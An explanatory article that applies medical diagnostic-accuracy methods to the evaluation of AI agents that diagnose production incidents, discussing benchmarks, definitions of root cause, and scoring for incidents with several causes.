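# Evaluating AI incident diagnosis agents with methods from diagnostic accuracy research

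## Incident diagnosis agents and the measurement of diagnostic tests

An incident is a period in which a service misses, or credibly threatens to miss, an objective its operators have set. For example, a payment system that should answer in half a second takes ten seconds, or a website returns errors to a tenth of its visitors. On-call engineers used to find the cause by reading graphs and searching logs. Companies now hand part of this work to diagnosis agents, which are language models that query a system's data through tools, over many steps, and report what caused the incident.

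Medical researchers have long studied a problem similar to measuring how often incident diagnosis agents' reports are right. Doctors use blood tests and scans to infer a hidden condition from indirect evidence, much as an agent infers the cause of an incident. Researchers who study diagnostic accuracy have exact terms for what makes such a conclusion correct and for the ways it can be wrong. Most of these terms also apply to incident diagnosis, though some fit less well.

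### From alarm to diagnosis

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning for one of the AI models behind Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant. Responses were stalling halfway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program that watches the ticket queue started an agent session. The agent had read-only access to the team's cloud accounts, connections to logs, tickets, deployment pipelines and code reviews, and an index of 107 written playbooks, of which it opens only the one that matches the ticket. Within 13 minutes and 35 seconds, it worked out what the alarm covered, measured the damage, classified it, ruled out rival explanations and posted its findings. It concluded that streams were stalling silently because of either a production bug or capacity scaling, noted that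 the stalls were reaching customers, and recommended a next step. The engineer on call read the findings and decided what to do. Of all the tool calls the team's agent makes, 96.9% only read data.

The agent reads mostly telemetry, the data that a running system records about itself. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds. Metrics are numbers over time, such as processor use or the error rate. Traces follow a request as one component calls another, and show where it slowed down or failed. Logs are timestamped lines of text that each program writes as it runs. Events are the platform's own records, such as a note that it restarted a container (a program packaged with everything it needs to run).

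The agents mostly use the same tools as engineers. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 90 problems on live test systems. Agents can query metrics through Prometheus, logs through Loki and traces through Jaeger, and can run commands in kubectl, the command-line tool for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Between 60 and 72% of the agents' tool calls were read-only kubectl commands, and an agent typically ran 19 to 28 of these before it changed anything.

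*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry. In one investigation, an agent had to name the component responsible for a single failure in a bank's system between 23:00 and 23:30 on 6 March 2021. It loaded the metrics and, for each one, kept the values above the 95th percentile. That left many suspicious components, so it discarded isolated spikes and kept only the components with a persistent anomaly: two databases and an application server named Tomcat01. It then pulled the traces that involved these three and found that the most common chain of calls ended with Tomcat01 calling itself. Tomcat01's logs recorded unstable network connections and failed memory allocations. The agent concluded that Tomcat01 was losing network packets.

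The answer key listed Tomcat01 as the component and network latency as the reason. Packet loss and latency are different faults, but the question asked only for the component, so the answer counted as correct. If the question had also asked for the reason, the same investigation would have scored zero.

Engineers distinguish between several things that are casually called "the problem". *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates them with a payment service whose new release stores objects in a cache that never empties. The release contains the *fault*, a condition that can produce incorrect behaviour. Memory filling up with stale objects is the *error*, an incorrect internal state. Payments slow down, the checkout service retries them, the retries add traffic, and eventually the service breaches its objective.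 This breach is the *failure*, a departure of the delivered service from its specification. The latency alert is a *symptom*, something an observer can see. The orders that customers abandon are the *impact*. Restarting a server may lower latency for a while, but the fault remains until it is removed, for example by rolling back the release. An agent has to work back from symptoms towards the fault, though engineers disagree about which link in such a chain to call the cause.

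### How medicine measures a test

The standard vocabulary comes from *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reports of diagnostic accuracy studies. The *index test* is the test under evaluation. The *target condition* is the disease or state it should detect. The *reference standard* is the best available method for establishing whether a patient has that condition. Calling it a gold standard makes the stronger claim that it never errs. *MetaBayesDTA* (Cerullo, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) notes that the usual statistical methods assume a perfect reference. The index test tends to be less accurate than the reference standard, but it is useful because it tends to be quicker, cheaper or less invasive.

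A diagnostic accuracy study applies the index test and the reference standard to the same patients and compares the results. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition who test positive on the index test. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition who test negative. The two can differ widely. Cerullo and colleagues reanalysed 13 studies of a questionnaire that screens older adults for dementia and found a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.66. The questionnaire therefore detects about 91 of every 100 people with dementia, but it also flags about 34 of every 100 people without it.

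The same arithmetic works for an incident when the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as "Did a recent deployment cause this incident?" A deployment is the release of new code or settings into the running system. Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents, deployments caused 300 of them, and its agent has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. These invented figures determine every cell of what medicine calls a two-by-two table.

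| | A deployment caused it | Something else caused it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent answers yes | 270 (true positives) | 70 (false positives) | 340 |
| Agent answers no | 30 (false negatives) | 630 (true negatives) | 660 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity (270 / 300) and specificity (630 / 700) are calculated from the table's columns. An engineer who has just received a "yes" needs the figure from the "yes" row, where 270 of 340 answers are right, about 79%. This figure is a predictive value, and it depends on how common deployment-caused incidents are.

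Overall, the agent is right 900 times in 1,000. Now imagine a second agent that finds only 210 of the 300 deployment-caused incidents but wrongly blames a deployment just 10 times. It is also right 900 times in 1,000. Its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity nearly 99%. A team that rolls back a release whenever the agent answers yes would make 70 needless rollbacks with the first agent and 10 with the second. A team that stops looking at deployments whenever the agent answers no would overlook 30 guilty ones with the first and 90 with the second. The single figure of 90% hides the whole difference. (A program that always answers no would score 70%.)

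### Carrying the terms across

The medical sources do not discuss incident agents, so the counterparts in this table are inferences from the definitions on each side.

| Medical accuracy study | Evaluation of a diagnosis agent |
|---|---|
| Patient | Incident |
| Target condition | The cause, as the evaluation defines it |
| Index test | The agent: model, surrounding program, tools and instructions together |
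| Reference standard | The method that evaluators use to establish what happened |
| Reference result for one patient | The recorded cause |
| Positive result | A diagnosis that names the cause in question |
| Patients without the condition | Incidents with another cause, or alarms with no fault behind them |
| Inconclusive result | Abstention: the agent reports that the evidence does not settle the cause |
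| Spectrum of mild, severe and atypical patients | Spectrum of easy, hard and atypical incidents |

The row on patients without the condition covers different cases depending on the question. For the deployment question, they are the 700 incidents with other causes, and any varied collection of incidents includes such cases. For the question of whether anything is broken at all, they are cases in which nothing is, and these are scarce. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen benchmarks, including its own, on whether they have cases in which the correct response is to change nothing. Only ORCA-bench clearly does, with 195 no-fault controls beside 884 incidents. AIOpsLab has them in part, and for the other eleven the answer was no or not stated. Scores from benchmarks without such cases resemble a sensitivity, because they measure how often an agent finds a fault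 that is present but not how often it would report a fault when there is none.

### Where the fit is loose

A laboratory test usually returns one of a few results, whereas an agent writes prose that someone has to interpret. Xu and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by giving the model a closed list of components and reasons in advance. Bi and colleagues ask for a ranked list of components and, for their main measure, check whether the first one is right. In Clark and colleagues' benchmark, a second language model compares the agent's text with the known cause on nine yes-or-no questions, and the diagnosis passes if its score reaches seven ninths. A result of 60% means something different under each of these rules, and the accuracy expected by chance also differs. A coin toss answers the deployment question correctly half the time, while a component drawn at random from the inventory has a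 median 3.45% chance of being right across Bi and colleagues' 90 cases.

Open answers are also hard to fit into the two-by-two table. If an agent blames the database for a failure that a deployment caused, its answer is both a false negative for deployments and a false positive for databases. Evaluators cannot place the Kiro diagnosis, "either a production bug or capacity scaling", in any cell until they decide whether naming two candidates counts as correct, half correct, or a partial abstention.

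A blood-sugar test measures the same substance in every sample, but an incident diagnosis agent chooses what evidence to examine, within limits set by its designers. Those limits can matter more than the agent's reasoning. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriFleetRCA*, describe an early version of their system that often failed to collect the field in which Kubernetes records why a container stopped. In one case a container had exceeded its memory limit, but the model could not see this without the field and reported a crash loop with a stated confidence of 0.8. The mistake disappeared when the researchers added the field. In one of Bi and colleagues' cases, the key evidence was a log line about refused connections, which appeared 43 times before the incident and 609 times during it. One published agent they tested follows fixed procedures and reads no logs when the chosen procedure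 has no step for them.

Bi and colleagues measured how much diagnostic accuracy depends on the program around the model, which researchers call the harness. They tested the same three mid-tier models on the same 90 cases, using both simple programs that leave every query to the model and published agents whose designers had scripted part of the investigation. Averaged over the models, the simple programs ranked a true root cause first in 65 to 77% of cases, compared with 16 to 53% for the published agents. It therefore makes little sense to speak of a model's diagnostic accuracy without specifying the harness. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) also point out in *EviRCA* that a single pass or fail cannot show whether an agent never found the evidence or found it and misread it.

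An agent can also give different diagnoses when it analyzes the same incident more than once. Many agents choose their words partly at random, but *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that even with this randomness turned off, results can shift with the way a server groups incoming requests. Patel and colleagues turned it off and still got different answers to the same injected fault, because the timing of restarts affected which log lines were available during analysis. Results from medical software built on language models also vary between runs. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system for retrieving rare diseases whose developers removed components that could not affect its ranking and reran it on 624 patients. The share of patients whose correct disease ranked first still changed by as much as 2.4 percentage points, and in one comparison the outcome changed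 for 57 patients.

Medicine has a milder form of this problem, since two radiologists may read the same scan differently. The problem is worse for incident benchmarks because their samples are small. With 90 cases, each case is worth more than a percentage point, so a two-point gap between two agents that have each run once is no evidence that one is better. Clark and colleagues ran every agent three times on each problem, and Fu and colleagues did the same at each reasoning level.

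The last difficulty is that the test keeps changing. Accuracy varies with the model: Bi and colleagues' simple programs were right in 60 to 71% of cases with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and in 74 to 87% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. It also varies with the harness. The best score on OpenRCA was 11.34% in 2025, and Wang and colleagues reached 40.6 to 43.9% in 2026. Most of that gain came from their design, since earlier agents reached at most 15.2% on matched models. At Kiro, the team can switch the model in a setting, and every correction from an engineer goes into all later sessions. By the following Sunday, the agent that had diagnosed the stalled streams was, strictly speaking, a slightly different index test. An accuracy figure for such a system therefore needs to be reported with the system's version and the date of the test.

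*The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025) lists the information needed to interpret an accuracy percentage in medicine: the population, the target condition, the index test, the accuracy measure, and a rule for events that interfere with the test, such as a patient coughing during a scan or breaking it off. Similarly, an agent may run out of time, or its model may refuse the task, and the evaluator has to choose how to count the case. One strategy that Fierenz and colleagues describe is to treat an interrupted test as a wrong result. Bi and colleagues in effect do this when they score a case without an answer as zero. Fu and colleagues allow three retries after a refusal and then record a failure. The choice can change a score substantially. For example, an agent that finishes 70 of 90 cases and gets 56 right scores 62% if unfinished cases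 count as wrong, and 80% if the evaluator drops them.

Even a fully specified accuracy figure covers only the answer, but an engineer also has to act on the evidence. For one fault, Patel and colleagues injected a network rule that blocked outgoing traffic. When the system searched the whole cluster, it named this cause correctly in all five runs but never cited the rule as evidence. It cited the symptoms instead, so an engineer who followed the citations would have inspected the wrong object. A diagnosis is grounded if it is correct and supported by evidence that links the cause to the observed failure, so none of the five diagnoses was grounded. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) reports correctness, evidence and efficiency separately. In its results, as cited by Fu and colleagues, agents named the right cause at a rate of 0.76 but gathered the full evidence for it at a rate of only 0.38.

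### Where recorded causes come from

All of these scores compare the agent's answer with a recorded cause, which evaluators usually get in one of three ways. In fault injection, researchers break a test system on purpose, so they know the cause "by construction rather than by annotation", as Patel and colleagues put it. In post-incident review, engineers reconstruct the cause after restoring the service, using records such as the tickets, alerts, telemetry, troubleshooting guides, history of attempted fixes and discussion among the people involved that *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026) lists. With user feedback, the engineers who receive a diagnosis mark it right or wrong, or correct it, as the Kiro team has done hundreds of times across thousands of completed runs. In all three cases, the recorded cause can be wrong or incomplete.

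## What counts as the cause of an incident

A recorded cause can be right or wrong only relative to a definition of "cause", and evaluators use several. The outage at Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites, shows how much these definitions differ. Its chief executive published a detailed review within hours of the main repair on 18 November 2025, and readers of that review reported different causes. Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack* blamed a change to a database's permissions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* named the propagation of a configuration file. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring service, named a component failure in bot management. Cloudflare's own one-line summary on its blog blamed a bug in the logic that generated the file.

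These four statements can all be true, because each describes a different event in the same chain. But an agent that answered "the permissions change" would match only the first, so evaluators can't calculate its accuracy until they choose the target condition.

### Two incidents

In Zhao and colleagues' payment-service example, a new release's unlimited cache fills the memory, and retries from the checkout service make the slowdown worse. The example is simple enough to test definitions on.

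The Cloudflare outage is messier. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that engineers changed the permissions on a database cluster at 11:05 UTC so that users could see details of tables they could already reach indirectly. An automated query that listed one table's columns did not specify a database, so after the change it also returned duplicate columns from a second database. Its output fed a "feature file", the list of traits that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a request comes from a bot. The model normally used about 60 features, but the new file had more than 200. The traffic-routing software on Cloudflare's servers reserved memory for at most 200 features, and its code did not handle the error when a file exceeded that limit. The software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

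Misleading symptoms led engineers to suspect an attack. The network kept failing and recovering because the query ran every five minutes and at first produced a bad file only when it reached an updated part of the cluster. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down at the same time by coincidence. Engineers also tried to repair Workers KV, a storage service that was failing only because it depended on the crashed software. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

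### The component where the fault began

The simplest way to define the cause of an incident is as the component where the fault began. Bi and colleagues use this definition for their 90 cases, nearly all of which have a single faulty component as the recorded cause. A program can check such an answer by comparing names, and researchers who inject a fault know where they put it. The engineer on call can also use the answer to decide which team to contact.

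The test can also be demanding. In Bi and colleagues' case of the refused connections, a configuration fault had cut off a service called inventory. Inventory logged no errors, and two published agents named cart, the service trying to call it, as the cause. In the payment example, an agent that names checkout, where the retries come from, makes a similar mistake.

Naming a place as the cause of an incident explains very little. The answer "the payment service" is correct whether the agent believes that the service has run out of memory or that its security certificate has expired. Zhao and colleagues therefore separate localisation, which ranks the places to look, from diagnosis, which explains the mechanism and gives evidence for it.

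Even the location of a fault can be unclear. At Cloudflare, the triggering change happened in the database cluster, the unfiltered query was in the program that built the feature file, and the Bot Management module crashed first. If a fault is any condition that can produce incorrect behaviour, the query and the module were both faulty before 11:05. An evaluator has to pick one of the three locations, but the phrase "where the fault began" doesn't determine which.

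### Component, time and reason

Xu and colleagues define a root cause in OpenRCA by three elements: the component where the failure originated, the time it started and the reason for it. For each failure, they randomly choose which one, two or three elements to ask for, from seven possible combinations. An answer earns a point only if every requested element matches.

The failures come from the AIOps Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2018. Xu and colleagues kept three systems with a total of 1,753 failure records, then cut the larger sets so that no system would dominate. Three engineers reviewed the remaining 412 records and removed any whose telemetry was missing, showed no cause or contradicted the label. That left 335 records, with 51 from a telecom database, 136 from a bank and 148 from an online market.

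Asking for a reason catches agents that find the right component but misunderstand what is wrong with it. It also makes guessing harder. The bank's failures involve 14 components and 8 reasons, so random guessing would get the component right about 7% of the time, and both the component and the reason less than 1% of the time. OpenRCA's overall score therefore averages results from questions of very unequal difficulty.

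The reasons the benchmark accepts typically describe the state of an affected component, such as "high disk I/O read usage" or "container read I/O load", rather than what put it in that state. For the payment service, the closest label of this kind would be high memory use, which Zhao and colleagues would call an error, the internal result of a fault. An agent that traced the memory problem back to the new release would have a better explanation, but the list of permitted answers might not include it.

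Start times are ambiguous too. Prince's account of the Cloudflare incident opens with significant failures at 11:20, but its timeline puts the permissions change at 11:05 and the first errors on customer traffic at 11:28. Xu and colleagues, who tested on telemetry sampled once a minute, accepted a start time within one minute of the recorded one. Under that rule, an agent would score zero if it gave one of these three times and the answer key used another.

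### The earliest condition an operator could have acted on

Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition, in the causal chain under investigation, that an operator could have acted on. In the payment example, this is the release's cache configuration.

This definition is useful because people investigate incidents to decide what to change. It also gives investigators a stopping point, since they could otherwise keep asking why the programmer forgot the limit and why nobody noticed. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis*, a study of surgical incidents in Scotland, cites a comparable definition of the root cause as the element whose correction would prevent similar incidents.

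However, the earliest condition depends on which chain of causes the investigator follows. *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) shows this with the example of a hospital patient who received another patient's medicine. One team might find that nobody checked the patient's wristband because it was missing, that it was missing because the printer had broken, and that the printer broke because it was poorly designed. Another team might start from two patients with similar names being in one room, and trace that back through a nursing shortage and a norovirus outbreak to careless infection control. Card considers both chains valid. A fuller diagram of the same incident has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors.

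Card also sees no reason to assume that the most distant cause is the best place to intervene. If staff could not give medicine without scanning the wristband, the broken printer could not lead to the same mistake again. This objection applies most strongly to methods that require a single root cause. Zhao and colleagues accept that an incident may have several actionable causes, but they still prefer the earliest condition on each chain.

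Who the operator is also matters. An on-call engineer can roll back a release, but only a manager can change the company's release policy. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) warn that hospital teams may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience" and leave out causes their organisation feels unable to address. An evaluator who treats the causes recorded in such investigations as the correct answers would penalise an agent for naming a cause that the team left out.

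The Cloudflare case shows that the earliest actionable condition can change with the scope of the investigation, even when the facts of the outage stay the same. In Prince's account, the permissions change triggers the sequence, although one could go back further to the assumption built into the query. A month later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) emphasised that the company tested software releases in stages but sent configuration changes to its whole network within seconds. If the investigation extends that far, the earliest actionable condition is the way Cloudflare deployed configuration changes.

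### Several necessary conditions and no root

Some safety researchers reject the search for a root cause altogether. Richard Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, argues that complex systems have so many defences that a catastrophe requires several small failures at once, each necessary but sufficient only in combination. He concludes that naming a root cause is "fundamentally wrong" and reflects a social need to blame something specific. Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applies this view to web operations. It argues that single causes are appealing partly because they are easy to explain and document, and seem to leave just one thing to fix.

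Many patient-safety researchers object to the term "root cause analysis". Peerally and colleagues list the name as the first of eight problems with the practice, because it implies that investigators can find one cause, or a few. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a 2025 review of investigations in community mental health services, adds that the phrase implies a linear chain. PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a primer for hospitals, describes a case in which a patient underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name, and investigators found 17 distinct errors. The primer notes that some people would prefer the name "systems analysis".

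Defenders of root cause analysis can reply that the method does not require a single cause, despite its name. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation*, for example, assumes that several causes together produce an event. This answers the objection to the method, but the objection still applies to a benchmark that records only one cause per incident.

Cook's view fits the Cloudflare outage well. The old permissions or a filtered query would have prevented the duplicates, and a higher limit would have let the file load. Cloudflare also said that customers would probably have been unaffected if the module had fallen back on safe default settings, or if the routing software had let traffic through when the module failed. In 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had completed work that would have prevented the outage, including safer configuration changes and better containment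 of failures. This supports Card's point that the best repair may lie well down the chain.

Still, whether a condition is necessary depends on the failure in question. Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's routing software saw no error pages, but the same file gave all their traffic a bot score of zero, so customers with rules against bots blocked legitimate visitors. The unhandled error was necessary for the error pages but not for the wrongful blocking.

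The main difficulty with scoring an agent under Cook's view is that it excludes too few conditions. If any contributing condition counts as correct, Card's medication error has more than 75 correct answers. If an answer must include them all, probably no agent will ever pass. An evaluator who adopts this view has to decide which conditions matter enough to list and how to score an answer that names only some of them.

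### The same answers under different definitions

The table applies the first three definitions to seven possible answers. The answer keys were constructed for illustration. For the payment service incident, they are the service itself, high memory use in it, and the release's unlimited cache. For the Cloudflare incident, they are the Bot Management module, an oversized file in it, and the permissions change. Every answer is assumed to give the recorded start time.

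| Agent's answer | Component | Component, time and reason | Earliest actionable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout is sending too many retries | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The payment service is running out of memory | Right | Right | Wrong |
| The new payment release has an unlimited cache | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The Bot Management module crashed | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The Bot Management module received an oversized file | Right | Right | Wrong |
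| A permissions change duplicated entries in the feature file | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Configuration changes reach every server without staged testing | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

An agent that blames memory in the first incident and the oversized file in the second scores 100% under the first two definitions and 0% under the third. An agent that blames the unlimited cache and the permissions change scores 50%, 0% and 100% under the three definitions, respectively. Under Cook's view, each of the seven answers is only part of an explanation. The last answer would become correct under the third definition if the evaluator used Cloudflare's December account.

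### Service, pod, node or line of configuration

Evaluators who agree on a definition can still disagree about how precise an answer must be. In Kubernetes, a service such as cart usually runs as several pods, interchangeable copies that each contain one or more containers. Each pod runs on a machine called a node. An answer might name any of these, or it might be more precise and name the setting or line of code at fault, such as the missing database filter in Cloudflare's query.

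Suppose an agent investigates 100 incidents and names one pod for each. In 80 cases the pod belongs to the faulty service, and in 50 of those it is also the faulty pod. The agent scores 80% if the answer key lists services and 50% if it lists pods. With 20 services of five pods each, a random guess would also be right more often at the service level (5%) than at the pod level (1%).

Bi and colleagues combined datasets with labels at different levels, such as service and pod. They convert an answer up to the label's level but not down. If the label is the cart service, any of its pods counts as correct, but if the label is one particular pod, "cart" is marked wrong. The rule is reasonable, but it can be generous. If a bad release has broken all ten of cart's pods, an agent that reports only one as broken still gets full credit.

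Nodes do not fit into the same hierarchy, because one node can host pods from many services and one service can have pods on many nodes. If a failing node slows down a pod of the cart service, an agent that names the pod or the service misses the cause.

In Bi and colleagues' results, accuracy varied considerably with the level of the label. Codex, a general-purpose coding agent, was right in 81% of cases with a service label, 73% with a pod label and 64% with a node label. FoA, a published agent that follows set procedures, scored 67%, 28% and 27%. NSigma, a statistical method that looks for unusually high metrics, did best on pods, scoring 55% there and 34% on services. Bi and colleagues attribute this to resource faults, which show up in the faulty component's own metrics. But the incidents differ between levels, and only 11 cases have a node label, so the level alone may not explain the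 gaps.

The right level of detail for a cause depends on what the engineer will do with the answer. An engineer needs a pod's name to restart it, and the service and version to roll back a release. If one of a service's ten pods is faulty and the agent names only the service, the engineer may restart the nine healthy pods too. Requiring the agent to name a line of configuration makes sense only if it can read the configuration.

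### Condition, stage and purpose

Medical researchers avoid much of this confusion by saying what a test is for. An HIV antibody test works well for established infections but can miss one in its first weeks, before the body has made enough antibodies. A PCR test for the coronavirus can stay positive after a pathas stopped being infectious, so it may be accurate for recent infection but misleading about whether the patient can safely visit a relative. The STARD reporting checklist therefore includes a test's intended use and clinical role as well as its accuracy.

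Incidents have stages too. At 13:05, Cloudflare's engineers reduced the damage by making Workers KV and a login service bypass the current routing software, before they had settled on the feature file as the trigger. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the trigger and began working to restore an earlier version. "The latest feature file is bad" was an excellent diagnosis for that purpose, but it left out the permissions change and the query, so it was only a start for the engineers who later had to prevent a recurrence.

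An evaluator could therefore ask an agent two questions about the same outage. For the first, the evaluator might provide telemetry from the first ten minutes and ask which recent change to reverse or which file to replace. For the second, the evaluator might provide the full history, including code and permissions, and ask which conditions allowed one bad file to stop traffic worldwide. An agent could do well on the first question and badly on the second, so each question needs its own recorded cause and accuracy figure.

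## Incidents with several causes

The scores described so far mostly assume that each incident has one recorded cause, but some test sets include incidents with several. *OpenRCA2 v1* (2026) is a set of 500 failures that researchers injected into test systems. One case, from a hotel-booking application, has two recorded causes, the services geo and profile. If an agent names only geo, an evaluator could call the answer right, half right or wrong.

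### Four situations that look alike

Several things are usually broken during an incident, but that doesn't mean the incident has several causes.

Sometimes two independent faults coincide. For example, an online shop's payment certificate expires on the same evening that the disk behind its search page fills up, so customers can neither pay nor search. The medical counterpart is comorbidity, in which one patient has two diseases, such as asthma and diabetes.

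Other incidents happen only when two conditions are present together. At Cloudflare, the permissions change did harm only because an existing query did not specify a database. G6PD deficiency, an inherited shortage of an enzyme that protects red blood cells, is a comparable medical case. Most people with the deficiency feel well until a trigger, such as the malaria drug primaquine, destroys their red blood cells. Most other people tolerate the drug, so the illness occurs only with both the deficiency and the trigger.

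In a cascade, one fault causes problems in other components, as when the payment release's unlimited cache leads to a burst of retries from checkout. This is like a disease with complications. Diabetes can damage the kidneys, and failing kidneys can cause anaemia, so a patient's chart may list three diagnoses that all began with diabetes.

A minor fault can also be unrelated to the failure. For example, Cloudflare's status page happened to go down during the outage. The equivalent in radiology is an incidental finding, such as a harmless kidney cyst on a scan for appendicitis.

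One way to tell these situations apart is to ask what would happen if someone repaired only one fault. The medical pairings in this table are analogies, not standard usage.

| Situation | Effect of repairing one fault | Medical counterpart | What belongs in the recorded causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | Its share of the damage ends and the rest continues | Comorbidity | Both faults |
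| Jointly necessary conditions | The failure ends | A predisposition and a trigger | Depends on the definition of "cause" |
| Cascade from one fault | Everything recovers, but only if it was the original fault | A disease and its complications | The original fault |
| Unrelated minor fault | The failure continues unchanged | Incidental finding | Only the fault behind the failure |

Repairing a suspected cause to see whether the failure stops can give a misleading result. If two independent faults would each have stopped all payments, repairing only one changes nothing, so both look unrelated to the failure. A cascade can also continue after its original cause is removed. If checkout's retries are enough to overload the payment service on their own, rolling back the release that started the slowdown will not end it. Researchers who inject faults can guard against the first error by repeating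 the test with each fault alone and with both together.

### Scores for a set of causes

Suppose a shop has an outage with three independent causes: an expired certificate (A), a full disk (B) and a bad routing rule (C). Components D, E and F are healthy. Agent X names A. Agent Y names A, B and D. Agent Z names all six. Each agent ranks its suspects from most to least likely, which in this example is also alphabetical order.

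| Score | Definition | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-hit | 1 if at least one named cause is correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact-set accuracy | 1 if the agent names every recorded cause and nothing else | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | Share of the named causes that are correct | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Recall | Share of the recorded causes that the agent names | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
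| Complete coverage within the top 3 | 1 if the first three names include every recorded cause | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any-hit and exact-set accuracy each give all three agents the same score. F1 ranks X last but gives Y and Z the same score. F1 is twice the number of correct names, divided by the number of names plus the number of recorded causes, which is 4/6 for Y and 6/9 for Z. But an engineer who trusts Y leaves the routing rule broken and wastes time on one healthy component, while an engineer who trusts Z repairs everything but also investigates three healthy components.

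Recall is sensitivity calculated over causes instead of patients, and precision is positive predictive value. Specificity is less useful here because most components in a large system are healthy. If the shop has 100 components, Z correctly rules out 94 of the 97 healthy ones, so its specificity is 97% even though half of the components it names as causes are healthy.

F1 weights precision and recall equally, but evaluators can change the weights. A general version, F-beta, treats recall as beta times as important as precision:

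F-beta = (1 + beta²) × precision × recall / (beta² × precision + recall)

With a beta of 2, X scores 0.38, Y 0.67 and Z 0.83. With a beta of 0.5, X scores 0.71, Y 0.67 and Z 0.56, so the ranking reverses. An evaluator therefore has to decide how much harm a false lead does compared with a missed cause. If an engineer can dismiss a false lead in a minute, Z is probably the best. If a program automatically restarts every component that the agent names, X may be safer.

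The number of recorded causes also affects an agent's scores. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of finding each cause, independently of the others, and never names a healthy component. With one cause, its expected any-hit and exact-set accuracy are both 80%. With three, its any-hit accuracy rises to 99% and its exact-set accuracy falls to 51%. A team could mistake either change for a change in the agent's ability.

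An evaluator must also choose whether to average the F1 scores of individual incidents or to pool all the names and causes before calculating F1. Suppose an agent diagnoses nine single-cause incidents perfectly, then correctly names one of the ten causes in a tenth incident and stops there. The mean of its ten F1 scores is 0.92, but its pooled F1 is 0.69 because the tenth incident contributes more than half of the causes. The mean suits a team that cares about how often a diagnosis is good, while a team that wants to know how many faults would go unrepaired is better served by pooling.

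These difficulties do not arise if every incident has one recorded cause and the agent may give only one answer, because any-hit, exact-set accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are then equal. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) uses this design for failures in data pipelines. Each task contains one fault, and the agent submits one object as the cause. However, such a benchmark cannot test whether an agent stops looking for causes too early.

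Any-hit scoring allows several causes but doesn't test whether an agent finds all of them. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) evaluated agents on 500 injected failures, each with one or two services recorded as causes. The agent named one service per failure, and its answer counted as correct if that service was among those recorded. An agent that always found one fault and never noticed a second would score 100%.

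### OpenRCA 2.0

The gap between any-hit and exact-set scores can be large. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading language models on 500 injected failures. On average, the models named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases but the exact set of causes in only 20.7%. In 61.5% of cases, they named a correct service and connected it to the observed symptom by a verified causal path.

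The paths come from PAVE, a labelling method by Fang and colleagues. Because researchers know where an injected fault starts, they can verify each step from the cause to the observed symptom. This helps distinguish a cascade from independent faults. If a broken payment service slows down checkout, checkout belongs on the path but is not a root cause.

*ops-lite*, an anonymous set of 500 injected failures, describes a similar procedure in more detail. A detector first confirms that a fault has observable effects. A program then starts from a registered description of the fault and lists the affected services, layer by layer, until it has a graph of the whole cascade. The set covers the same three applications as *OpenRCA2 v1*: a train-ticket system, a hotel-booking system and a demonstration shop.

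Both sets exclude incidents whose causal graphs contain a loop. This makes the labels cleaner, but it removes a realistic kind of failure. Both sets would exclude the payment incident if its graph showed checkout's retries feeding back into the payment service.

The drop from 76.0% to 61.5% means that about one in five of the cases where an agent named a correct service lacked a verified path. Fang and colleagues call these ungrounded diagnoses. An agent might reach one by noticing that a service looks abnormal without working out how it could have caused the symptom.

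The larger drop, from 76.0% to 20.7%, is harder to interpret. The low exact-set figure alone is not evidence that models overlook additional faults. In 55.3% of cases, the models found a correct service but got the set wrong. They may have missed a second cause, added a healthy service, or mistaken part of a cascade for another cause. If a case has only one recorded cause, an answer that includes the correct service can fail the exact-set test only by naming extra services. Reporting precision and recall separately for single-cause and multiple-cause incidents would show which error is more common.

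The 76.0% figure is the average share of cases in which agents identified a correct service. Lu and colleagues cite it as the share of agents that identified a correct service, but 76.0% of the 11 models would not be a whole number.

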